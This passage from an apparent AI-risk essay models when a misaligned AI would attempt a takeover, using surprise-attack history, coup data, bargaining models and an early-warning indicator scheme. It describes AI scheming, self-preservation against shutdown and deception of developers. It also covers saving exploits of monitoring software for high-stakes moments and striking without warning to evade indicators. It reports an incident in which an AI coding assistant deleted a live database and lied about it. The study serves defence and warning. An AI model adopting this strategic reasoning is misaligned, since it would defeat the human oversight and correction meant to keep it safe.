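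A short formula gives the expected date for any number of AIs. Write each guess as μ + σZ, where μ is the average guess, σ is the standard deviation, and Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest guess belongs to the AI with the lowest Z. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the lowest of n draws lies on average as far below zero as the highest lies above it. Call that distance m(n). Then

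expected date of first attempt = μ − σ × m(n)

For 3, 10 and 1,000 draws, m(n) is 0.85, 1.54 and 3.24. With titotal's numbers, the first attempt comes at 8.3, 6.9 and 3.5 years on average. These averages are slightly earlier than the most common dates in the simulations because a few very low guesses pull them down.

The formula assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes. Systems that learn from much the same data by much the same methods will probably share some, and copies of one model may share nearly all of them. Let r be the correlation between any two guesses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Split each error into a part Y that all the AIs share and a part Z that belongs to one AI alone, both drawn from the same bell curve as before:

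guess = μ + σ × (√r × Y + √(1 − r) × Z)

The shared part moves every guess by the same amount, so it has no effect on how far the lowest guess falls below the rest, and its own average is zero. Only the private part spreads the guesses out. So

expected date of first attempt = μ − σ × √(1 − r) × m(n)

A correlation of r multiplies the gap by √(1 − r). If r is 0.9, that factor is 0.32, and the gap for a thousand AIs falls from 6.5 years to about 2, so the first attempt comes at about 8 years instead of 3.5.

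Correlated guesses make an early warning less likely, because the shared error, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, can still make the whole group too cautious at once. In roughly one case in seven, the first of the thousand AIs would wait the full 10 years or longer, which would practically never happen with independent guesses. Humans would also have less time to use a warning if they got one. If governments need three years to agree on a response and enforce it, they would finish more than three years before the typical AI is ready when guesses are independent, but a year after it is ready when guesses are correlated.

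The average guess could also be wrong. If AIs overrated themselves and guessed 7 years on average instead of 10, the first attempt would come 3 years earlier, whatever the correlation. Experimenters can measure this kind of overconfidence in today's models, though on much smaller tasks.

Real AIs would not all start plotting on the same day, so in another version titotal has developers release better and better models over five years. The preparation a model actually needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the models' guesses of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The weak early models have a head start, and the better ones arrive too late to stop them from alerting humans.

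titotal accepts that the argument fails if an AI can go from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, but considers that extremely unlikely. In one simulation, titotal spread the releases over fifty years, with early models that needed a century of preparation and late ones that needed a single year. Even a very overconfident early model planned to wait about seventy years. A late model released in year fifty was ready in year fifty-one and attacked first, with enough preparation. When titotal cut the century to seventy years, the first attack was premature again. So a well-prepared AI attacks first if progress is fast and even overconfident early models expect to need a long time to prepare.

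The AIs could also cooperate and restrain their reckless members. titotal doubts that such a coalition would last. If even a tenth of the AIs were irrational, the others could not rely on them. Any member might also gain by betraying the plot, and humans might detect the effort to police it. titotal's reply depends on the AIs being "trained in wildly different conditions". If most of them are copies of two or three models, they have less reason to distrust one another. Their guesses are also highly correlated, so one AI is less likely to act well before the others.

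Another worry is that a laughable attempt could wrongly persuade people that there is nothing to fear, since the AI that most overestimates its chances is probably also bad at carrying out an attack. titotal thinks this would matter only if there were few rogue AIs, because people would catch on after a series of increasingly strong attempts. But they would have to be spread over enough time, and correlation between the AIs would bring the attempts closer together.

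Several AIs might act at about the same time rather than one after another. titotal suggests that one exposed attempt could set off others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown. The waiting model shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI with k = 0.5 expects a replacement rate of 0.1 and is waiting for an 83 per cent chance of success. Then another company's AI fails in public, governments order every developer to inspect and retrain its models, and the expected rate rises to 2. The AI should now act as soon as its chance reaches 20 per cent, so if it already has a 40 per cent chance, it should act immediately. A crackdown could therefore cause hidden AIs to act before they are ready, which would mostly be good for humans, but it could also turn one weak attempt into several stronger, simultaneous ones.

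### Saving a surprise for high stakes

An AI might also delay actions smaller than a bid for power, such as exploiting a flaw in the software its developers use to monitor it. If it uses the flaw today, it gains something, but the developers may notice and fix it. States have the same problem with cracked codes and double agents. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a government should risk revealing such a resource by using it, and when it should save the resource for something more important.

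He illustrated the answer with a dice game. The winnings he gives fit a game in which every roll costs $3.50 and the player may cash in once, for three times the number on the die. A player who waits for a roll of at least T then wins on average

3 × (T + 6)/2 − 3.5 × 6/(7 − T)

dollars. The first term is three times the average of the rolls from T to 6. The second is the cost of the rolls it takes, on average, to get one of them. Cashing in on the first roll is worth $7. Waiting for a three or better is worth $8.25, which is the most the player can expect. Holding out for a six loses $3, because it takes six rolls on average, costing $21, to win $18.

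Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret ways of breaking into a computer system. The stakes s vary from year to year, and the owner knows only this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future. The owner picks a threshold T and uses the resource whenever s is at least T. Four more quantities matter:

- G(T) is the average gain from a use, given that threshold.
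- P, the persistence, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it.
- S, the stealth, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it.
- w is the discount factor. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

Let V be the value of the resource. With probability Pr(s ≥ T), the owner uses it, gains G(T), and keeps a resource worth wSV. Otherwise the owner waits and keeps a resource worth wPV. So

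V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. If persistence is 0.1, the owner should use it at once, however low the stakes, but if persistence is 1, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 4. Higher stealth lowers the threshold. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3 if stealth is 0.1, but has no reason to wait if stealth is 0.8, because using the resource then doesn't reduce its chance of surviving.

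Waiting also makes more sense when enormous gains are possible but rare. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the owner of the ordinary die should accept any roll of 3 or higher. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the owner should pass up the 4 and wait for at least an 8.

Governments don't always follow this advice. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, abruptly stopped exporting them, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do the same again. Axelrod and Iliev think China used this power far too early, because its dominance would probably have lasted for years and any use of it would be obvious. By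 contrast, the makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had good reason to hurry. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and it would have lost much of its power if someone had found and fixed them.

An AI's hidden advantage over its developers would often resemble China's, in that using it would be conspicuous and the largest prize would be far bigger than any ordinary one. We should therefore expect the AI to behave well when the stakes are ordinary. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, and this warning also applies to a developer whose AI has handled ten thousand routine tasks without incident. But developers partly control the advantage's persistence, meaning how long it lasts if the AI doesn't use it. If engineers hunt for flaws constantly and fix them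 within days, an AI that has found one must use it soon or lose it. It will then tend to spend its advantages on small gains, such as a few hours of extra computing power, and each use gives people another chance to catch it.

The model suits thefts and sabotage of this kind better than a final bid for power. It assumes that the owner doesn't control the stakes, but an AI might create its own opportunity. Also, an AI that had taken control for good would no longer care whether its trick would work again.

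### When bargaining fails

In the models so far, humans only react, but in the bargaining model of war they can also make offers. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fight when a deal could spare both sides the damage. Powell (2006) sums up his answers as follows: leaders may lack information, be fighting over something they cannot divide, or be unable to commit to the deal.

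*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, states the model in general terms. Call everything the two sides are dividing 1. Let p be the AIs' chance of winning a war, and let d be the fraction of the total that the war would destroy. On average, a war is worth p(1 − d) to the AIs and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the humans. Both sides therefore do better with any deal that gives the AIs a share between

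p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The distance between the two limits is exactly d, so the room for a deal equals the damage the war would do and doesn't depend on who is stronger.

If the sides disagree about p, the room shrinks. Let a be the chance of winning that the AIs give themselves, and b the chance that the humans give them. No deal is possible if

a − b > d/(1 − d)

If a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything, a disagreement of more than 25 percentage points about who would win is enough to rule out a deal. The less destructive a war seems, the smaller the disagreement needed, and at 5 per cent destruction about 5 points is enough. Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident about winning, because many will see AIs as tools and never consider that they could bargain with one.

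If the AIs already hold a share q, they prefer war to the status quo only if p(1 − d) is greater than q. An AI that owns nothing and has no rights has a q of zero, so in this model any chance of winning makes war more attractive than the status quo.

A shift in power can rule out a deal even if the side that is gaining offers everything it can today. Suppose humans and AIs are bargaining over two years of resources, with each year's resources worth 1. A war this year would settle who controls both years' resources but destroy a fifth of them. The humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning this year and expect a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, the AIs can offer them at most all of this year's resources, worth 1. Next year the AIs need only offer what the humans could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.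 The total of 1.08 is less than 1.44, so the humans should attack now.

Goldstein cites Fearon's later argument that rational sides can often keep the peace if power shifts gradually, because they can adjust the terms as they go. Sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous, and AI development might produce them. Some of the issues that humans and AIs would most want to settle would themselves shift power. Agreeing to keep an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later dispute, and allowing AIs to improve themselves would weaken humans. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive advantage in the next war.

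Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies the off-switch on its own. An AI earns one unit of reward at each step of time. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares a lot about the distant future. At every step there is a chance that humans will shut it down, which plays the part that h played in the waiting model, so call it h again. The AI can instead seize control at a one-off cost C and run undisturbed for ever. Its incentive to seize control is the difference in value:

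(−C + γ/(1 − γ)) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The AI gains by seizing control as long as C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, obedience is worth 50.25 and control is worth 99, before subtracting what the AI gives up to take over. The AI would therefore give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to take over. This limit, C*, falls to 3.74 with γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown. With γ at 0.5, the AI would not take over even if it faced a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at every step. If humans never shut it down, C* is −1, so the AI would be worse off taking over even if it had to give up nothing to do so.

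Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI's incentive is zero or positive and each side knows the other's incentives, there is no stable peace. The humans expect an attack and move to prevent it, so the AI has no reason to hold back. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could make an attack more likely, even between two rational players. An off-switch could create such a loop, since h grows as humans worry more, and a larger h increases what the AI gains by acting first.

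This paper seems to predict an early confrontation, but largely because it assumes that every takeover succeeds and that an AI never improves its odds by waiting. Under those assumptions, the best time to act is either at once or never. If an attempt could fail and failure meant deletion, the far-sighted AI in the example, facing a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt carried no other penalty. If waiting could improve the AI's odds, the problem would again be the one in the waiting model. The game also assumes that humans know what the AI's incentive is. Humans who don't know will go on trusting an AI that they should have switched off, so the spiral of mutual fear applies only after people have recognised the danger.

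### Paying an AI not to gamble

All these models treat an AI as an agent that compares gambles, so its attitude to risk matters a lot. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that developers train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

The paper compares two misaligned AIs that each have a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. The first is risk-neutral, which means that it values an even chance of everything as highly as half of everything for certain. To keep it loyal, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it would have little reason to believe them. The second AI gets a satisfaction of

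u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

from owning x dollars, where α measures how strongly it dislikes risk. In the paper's main example α is 0.01. The satisfaction from $100 is 0.63, from $500 it is 0.99, and no fortune can bring it above 1. A 50 per cent chance of the universe is therefore worth 0.5 to this AI.

Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of x dollars is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) to the AI, which passes 0.5 at about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, a wage of around 10 cents a day is worth the same as that sum.

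More generally, let c be the chance that humans pay and p the chance that a takeover succeeds. The smallest offer that works is

x = −(1/α) × ln(1 − p/c)

If the AI's trust in the humans rises from 51 to 90 per cent, the price falls from $394 to about $81. An AI with an α ten thousand times smaller, which would treat a gamble over $1,000 almost as a person treats one over small change, would cost about $3.94 million. That is roughly $1,000 a day, and the paper notes that a day's work from a superintelligent AI would be worth far more.

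Developers could also make an AI too risk-averse. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. The AI in the main example cooperates, but if α were ten times larger, it would steal the $10. An AI made too risk-averse to revolt might therefore steal small amounts instead, and many small, safe thefts would be harder to recognise as a bid for power than one large, risky theft.

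Nobody yet knows how reliably training can produce this attitude in an AI that is misaligned in other ways. The paper expresses cautious optimism because many different values of α would work and developers can easily reward the right choices. Even if training works, the formula has no solution once p is as large as c, so no payment will deter an AI that is at least as confident of winning as of getting paid. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests making deals with weaker AIs first, including paying them to reveal that they are misaligned.

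Such deals would make bids for power much rarer, but they would also leave humans less chance to fight back against any that risk-averse AIs still made. If AIs are 90 per cent sure that humans will pay, a large enough offer satisfies every risk-averse AI whose chance of winning is below 90 per cent. Any risk-averse AI that still made a bid would therefore expect at least a 90 per cent chance of winning.

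## What the history of surprise attacks shows

An AI that waits for good odds also has good reason to strike without warning. States have often attacked each other this way, and their archives record what the victims knew beforehand and what they did about it. Most of the scholarship is about why D, the day people recognise the danger, comes so late. The same cases are evidence about N, the point of no return, because some victims recovered and others never did.

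### Failing to see and failing to act

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year, and in late November Washington had sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning. Yet according to *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article by A. R. Northridge from the CIA's archives, nobody in the American defence establishment suspected that a Japanese fleet was near Hawaii.

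The best-known explanation comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Clues to the attack were scattered among several government agencies, and nobody at the centre put them together. Some were lost among signs that pointed to a Japanese attack further south or on Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. Wohlstetter called the useful clues signals and the distracting ones noise.

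In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts blames political leaders rather than intelligence services, arguing that the services usually did warn the leaders, who did not believe them. In 1950, the United States picked up many signs that China was about to enter the Korean War. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, recounts that General Douglas MacArthur and his staff thought Chinese intervention possible but irrational, and refused to act even while it was happening.

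If Wohlstetter is right, governments need better ways to put clues together, but if Betts is right, better intelligence would change little. Betts's argument also shows that the sum W = N − (D + R) is too vague, because it defines D as the day "people" recognise the attempt without specifying which people. An analyst may recognise the danger weeks before the leader who can order a response, and R begins only when the leader recognises it.

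The two failures are hard to separate in practice. Wohlstetter wrote in 1965 that the problem of warning was inseparable from the problem of decision. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) pairs her remark with Schelling's foreword to her book, which lists many ordinary habits that cause surprise. In Schelling's account, everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with the danger, or the officials in charge disagree and put off deciding. People also wait until they are certain of the crisis, and by then they have usually missed their chance to act. Ephraim Kam's 1988 study of surprise from the victim's side finds similar problems at every level, from the assumptions of a single analyst to the pressures on a cabinet.

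In *Stratagem* (1969), Barton Whaley objects that the picture of signals and noise leaves out the attacker, who may have made the noise on purpose. He studied 168 military operations in sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968, and found at least some specific warning in every surprise and deception in about four-fifths of the large-scale ones. He argues that a good deception leaves the victim "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", rather than just confused.

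In ten of Whaley's cases, the victim obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Five sets were fakes the attacker had planted, and the victims believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the victims dismissed four. Whaley also found that being good at deception gave a country little protection against being deceived. A developer watching for signs of misalignment faces the same difficulty if the AI knows which signs the developer is looking for, because the AI can then supply reassuring ones.

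### The cost of false alarms

Leaders who ignore warnings are not always being foolish. Suppose that preparing for an attack costs C, and that meeting an attack unprepared costs L more than meeting it prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of an attack, p, satisfies

p > C/L

If preparing for an attack would prevent a loss 50 times as large as the cost of preparing, a government should prepare as soon as the probability of attack passes 2 per cent. But if it acts at that threshold, on average 49 of every 50 alarms will be false, and few leaders could keep their jobs after ordering that many needless mobilisations.

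Defenders can also wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must either alert a decision-maker now or wait until the situation is clearer. Waiting makes the estimated probability of an attack more accurate but uses up time. If the point of no return is day 30 and a response takes 5 days, evidence that arrives after day 25 is too late for a response to finish in time, however conclusive it is.

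False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Of the 163 operations for which Whaley had usable records on this, 20 followed at least one false alert, and the attacker achieved surprise in 17 of those (85 per cent). Attackers achieved surprise in 85 of the other 143 (59 per cent). Twenty cases is a small sample, and historians may be more likely to find an earlier false alarm when the real attack succeeded. In at least five of the 17 cases, some of the "false" warnings had been correct when the source gave them, but the attacker then postponed. Such delays were common, and about 44 per cent of the operations with a planned date started late. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, was one of the sources who lost credibility through such delays shortly before giving an accurate final warning.

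An AI that postponed its bid for power would make anyone who had correctly warned about it look wrong, even if it didn't intend to.

### What surprise gains the attacker

Whaley's data also give a rough measure of how much surprise helps an attacker. He tried to list every case of strategic surprise or deception in his sixteen wars, meaning those that affected the victim's mobilisation, deployments or overall strategy, and found 68. He added 47 smaller examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. He rated the intensity of surprise in each operation by how many of five things the victim got wrong: whether an attack would come, when, where, in what strength and by what methods. He then compared each operation's result with what the attacker had hoped for.

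| Things the victim got wrong | Operations | Attacker suffered defeat | Attacker met or exceeded its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59% | 17% |
| 1 or 2 | 58 | 16% | 66% |
| 3 to 5 | 50 | 2% | 74% |

Casualties followed the same pattern. Attackers who achieved surprise inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 for those who did not. Mass surrenders account for much of that difference. When Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, the averages fell to 5.3 with surprise and 1.1 without it.

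These numbers probably exaggerate the effect. Whaley did not choose the operations without surprise at random, and he warns that his sample badly under-represents them. His method is also somewhat circular. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that lopsided casualties and unexpectedly good or bad results are clues that surprise or deception was present. If he looked harder for surprise in battles with lopsided results, he would have found more of it there, even if it had contributed nothing to those results. The gap between 2 per cent and 59 per cent is too wide for this to explain easily, but it does not measure the effect of surprise alone.

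Surprise also let attackers succeed with smaller forces. In the wars after 1918, attackers who achieved both surprise and their aims had, on average, only 10 to 20 per cent more force than the defenders. The few who achieved their aims without surprise had at least 40 per cent more. If this carries over to AI, a system could have a decent chance of success when it was only about as strong as the people opposing it, provided they did not expect the attack. In the waiting model, that would raise k, the rate at which the AI's chances grow, and make its best moment to act come earlier.

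### Winning the battle and winning the war

Betts and another scholar of surprise, Michael Handel, held that attackers who achieve surprise usually win the opening phase of a war but seldom the war itself. Whaley's percentages cannot be used to test this because they describe individual operations. His list of cases is more useful and suggests that the claim depends on whose wars are counted.

The list includes Germany's attacks of 1940 and 1941. Denmark gave in within hours, the Netherlands within five days, Yugoslavia within two weeks and France within about six weeks. Germany went on to lose the war, but these countries regained their independence largely because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were still fighting it. A surprise attack could be enough to defeat a small country for good if it had no powerful allies.

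The countries that recovered had land, troops or allies that the attacker could not reach in time. Germany expected to destroy the Soviet army and win within a few months, as War on the Rocks recounts, but the Soviet Union had space to retreat into and millions more men to call up. North Korea took Seoul three days after invading the South in June 1950, but an American-led force pushed it back. A lecture from CHDS, an American centre for homeland security, describes such reversals as a regular part of surprise, because the victim's weaknesses are exposed only for a while and the attacker can suffer a devastating setback afterwards. A heavy first blow also does not reliably make the victim give up, and the most damaging surprises have tended to lead to particularly bloody wars.

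So the reassuring half of the claim holds only for victims with strategic depth or allies. Humanity has plenty of depth because it is spread over every continent, but it has no outside ally to liberate it. The nearest equivalent would be AI systems that stayed on humanity's side.

### Pearl Harbor, June 1967 and October 1973

Past surprise attacks show how much the victim's ability to fight back depends on what survives the first strike. In June 1967 Israel bombed Egypt's air force on the ground at the start of the Six-Day War. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

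| | Pearl Harbor, 1941 | June 1967 | October 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | United States | Egypt | Israel |
| Warning available | Decoded messages, a war warning ten days earlier, a radar sighting | Three weeks of open crisis | Visible troop build-ups, a spy's warning the night before |
| Time to respond | Under an hour after the radar sighting | Minutes | About ten hours after the spy's warning |
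| Reserves left | Aircraft carriers, fuel stores, shipyards, an untouched economy | An army in the desert without air cover | An air force, most of the army still to call up, American supplies |

At Pearl Harbor, radar operators saw the Japanese aircraft at about seven in the morning, but the officer they told assumed the planes were American bombers due from the mainland. The attack began just before eight. Northridge's claim that it crippled America's power to retaliate for more than a year seems too strong, since the United States sank four Japanese aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway only six months later. The American carriers were available for that battle because they had been away from Pearl Harbor during the attack. Whaley lists Midway as a Japanese deception that failed because poor security let the Americans see through it and prepare an ambush.

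Israel's surprise attack in 1967 left Egypt little chance to fight back. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert and closed a vital shipping route to Israel, so both sides knew that war was likely, but the timing and method of the attack surprised Egypt. Israeli pilots flew in low after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed, and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a morning. Egypt's army in Sinai could do little in open desert under constant air attack, and Egypt accepted a ceasefire within four days.

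In 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, so it took the build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise. Israel had also raised its alert earlier that year, at some expense, and no attack had come. Most of its army were reservists, and Israel planned on having about two days' notice to call them up. To have them in place when the attack came on the afternoon of 6 October, it had to give the order by 4 October. Around that time, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, and Israel noticed. A spy gave Israel a far clearer warning, but only on the night before the attack.

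Nikki Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and Israel's ten hours of warning were a partial success. They were too few to stop Egypt from crossing the canal or Syria from overrunning much of the Golan Heights, but they let Israel begin its call-up before the attack. The land Israel took in 1967 also helped. Whaley had written in 1969 that it would let Israel fight a defensive campaign on ground it held. The desert between the canal and Israel's cities gave Israel days to recover, and by the end of the month its troops were on the Egyptian side of the canal.

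Each victim therefore faced two points of no return, one after which it could not save what the attacker hit first and another after which it could not win the war. The Americans lost battleships in 1941 and the Israelis lost their canal defences in 1973, but both could still win. In 1967 the two points came at almost the same time, because Egypt had concentrated the air force it most depended on at a few airfields and could not replace the planes within the week the war lasted.

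Whether a surprise attack succeeds also depends on what the attacker wants. In 1967 Israel needed only to defeat the Egyptian army on its border, not to conquer Egypt. Egypt in 1973 wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, and although its army ended the war in trouble, the country later recovered all of Sinai by treaty. Japan needed the United States to accept a Japanese empire in Asia, which it could not achieve by sinking ships.

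An AI's bid for power resembles Japan's war more than Israel's in this respect, because it aims at permanent control over everyone. Such an unlimited aim makes an open struggle more likely. But an AI would not need to occupy every country at once if it could destroy people's ability to act together. If governments and armies relied on a few communication networks and cloud companies to organise any response, an attack on those could cripple the response, much as Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields crippled its air force.

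### How far the comparison goes

All these attackers were humans commanding other humans, which gave the victims some of their best warnings. In late May 1941 an informant correctly told Louis Lochner, an American reporter in Berlin, that Germany would invade the Soviet Union at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June. Whaley traced the tip through a retired German general to a serving one. A plan that thousands of people must carry out will usually reach someone who opposes it and is willing to talk. Copies of one AI that share a goal might have no such dissenters, though human collaborators or differently trained AIs could still reveal the plan.

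Human attackers also have to move troops and equipment. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought surprise rarely worked well on a large scale, because big armies are slow and easy to see. Whaley replies that deception can turn even this to the attacker's advantage, by giving the victim an innocent explanation for what it sees. An AI preparing inside computer networks would have less activity to explain. It could copy itself without physically moving anything, and its ordinary work might give it the access it needed. If it also needed factories and weapons, it would face a problem closer to the one Clausewitz described.

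Victims of past attacks usually knew who their enemies were. In the 63 large-scale cases where Whaley recorded the type of surprise, the victim misjudged the place of the attack in 75 per cent, but misjudged whether it would come in only 46 per cent. People who thought of an AI as a tool would be wrong about the most basic of his five questions, whether to expect an attack, and might even be relying on the AI to watch for one.

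The record also makes defenders' chances look better than they would be against an AI with no use for people. Attackers who wanted land, workers or a favourable treaty had reason to leave the victim's society in existence. Such an AI could deliberately choose a weapon that would leave no reserves to call up, for example an engineered disease, and nothing in Whaley's sixteen wars resembles that.

Some differences favour humans, though. War on the Rocks notes that attackers often believe they can win with a single blow, and that mistake helped several victims survive and recover. An overconfident AI could make it too. But an AI that judged its chances well and saved its surprise for when it would count most, as Axelrod's model recommends, would avoid mistakes like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

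### Indications and warning

Intelligence services responded to this history by trying to decide in advance what to look for. The method, called indications and warning, took shape in the United States after the Second World War, when analysts listed the steps an enemy would have to take before launching missiles or moving an army. An indicator is a step on the list, such as moving field hospitals to the border, and an indication is evidence that the step is being taken, such as a photograph of the hospitals. Agreeing on the list early makes it harder for officials to explain away each sign as it appears.

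Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI for IST, the think tank behind the loss-of-control scale. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to share its developers'
- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- deception, in which it systematically creates false beliefs
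- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as computer access or human help
- goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations
- drift, in which its good behaviour gradually degrades after release

They define six warning levels, based on where these behaviours appear and how often, but decline to say which level the world has reached. At level 0 nobody has observed any of the behaviours, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 3, incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators appear together. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has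 broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

They acknowledge three limits. Loss of control could happen in ways nobody has listed. The systems may already be in large-scale use by level 4. And AI systems act faster than people, so there may be too little time to intervene after detection.

The list also differs from its military model in how much it reveals about timing. Field hospitals near a border suggest that an attack is close, but most of the seven indicators describe an AI's character, and a tendency to deceive could be present for years before any bid for power. The indicator most like a military preparation is unauthorised acquisition of resources. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest watching for it in unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and data leaving the system. These signs could help to indicate when an attempt might come, as well as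 showing that one was possible.

Other indicators will produce many false alarms. The report counts insecure code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, and cites a study of more than 7,700 AI-written files that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of the code. If ordinary bad programming sets off the alarm, people will soon stop believing it, as they did with the discredited spies Whaley describes.

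The thresholds are also hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The report finds three indicators in this case (deception, self-preservation and scheming), which together with the concealment and harm meet most of the description of level 4. But the report also calls the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2. The wording doesn't make clear whether every condition must hold or any one is enough, so two officials could read the same incident and disagree about whether humanity was close to losing control.

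A more serious problem is that the level rises only when people observe incidents. This suits the gradual loss of control that the paper describes as most likely. But a capable AI planning a decisive strike would try to avoid causing incidents, and it could have read the list, so the level might stay at 1 or 2 until it jumped to 5.

Even in the gradual case, the scale leaves little time to act. Verma places the point after which people can no longer reverse the situation between levels 3 and 4. If governments wait for the consistent pattern of incidents that defines level 3, they have to agree on a response and carry it out before level 4, and nobody knows how long that would take.

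## What the record of coups shows

Unlike a surprise attack from abroad, a coup is carried out by people who already work for the state, usually a small group of officers, who use its own soldiers and radio stations to take it over. A misaligned AI would probably start from a similar position, because its developers and users would already have given it passwords, servers and routine work inside companies and ministries. Coups are also common enough to study statistically, and many are short enough to be measured in hours.

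### How often coups succeed

The standard dataset comes from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally and openly try to remove the country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By these rules, there were 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

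Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, use ten days instead and get similar totals. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that failed coups usually collapse within days, and individual cases are consistent with this. The plotters who removed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days. Venezuela's president was out of office for 47 hours in 2002, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

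Coups have become much rarer since the mid-1960s. It is less clear whether they have also become more successful, which is what Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa* reports. Powell and Thyne found a burst of success from 2003 to 2010, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. But *Coups and regimes*, which uses their data as of October 2024, lists 491 attempts and 245 successes. That is 34 more attempts and 18 more successes than the 2011 totals, so 53 per cent of the added attempts succeeded, though revised coding may explain part of the difference. Powell and Thyne have since provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they warn that substantial revisions are coming.

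Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose when to move, and do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. On this view, the success rate of coups measures how much risk plotters will accept and says little about the strength of the governments they attack, so it does not imply that an AI's bid for power would have even odds. In the waiting model, the AI's odds when it acts similarly depend on how soon it expects its developers to replace it.

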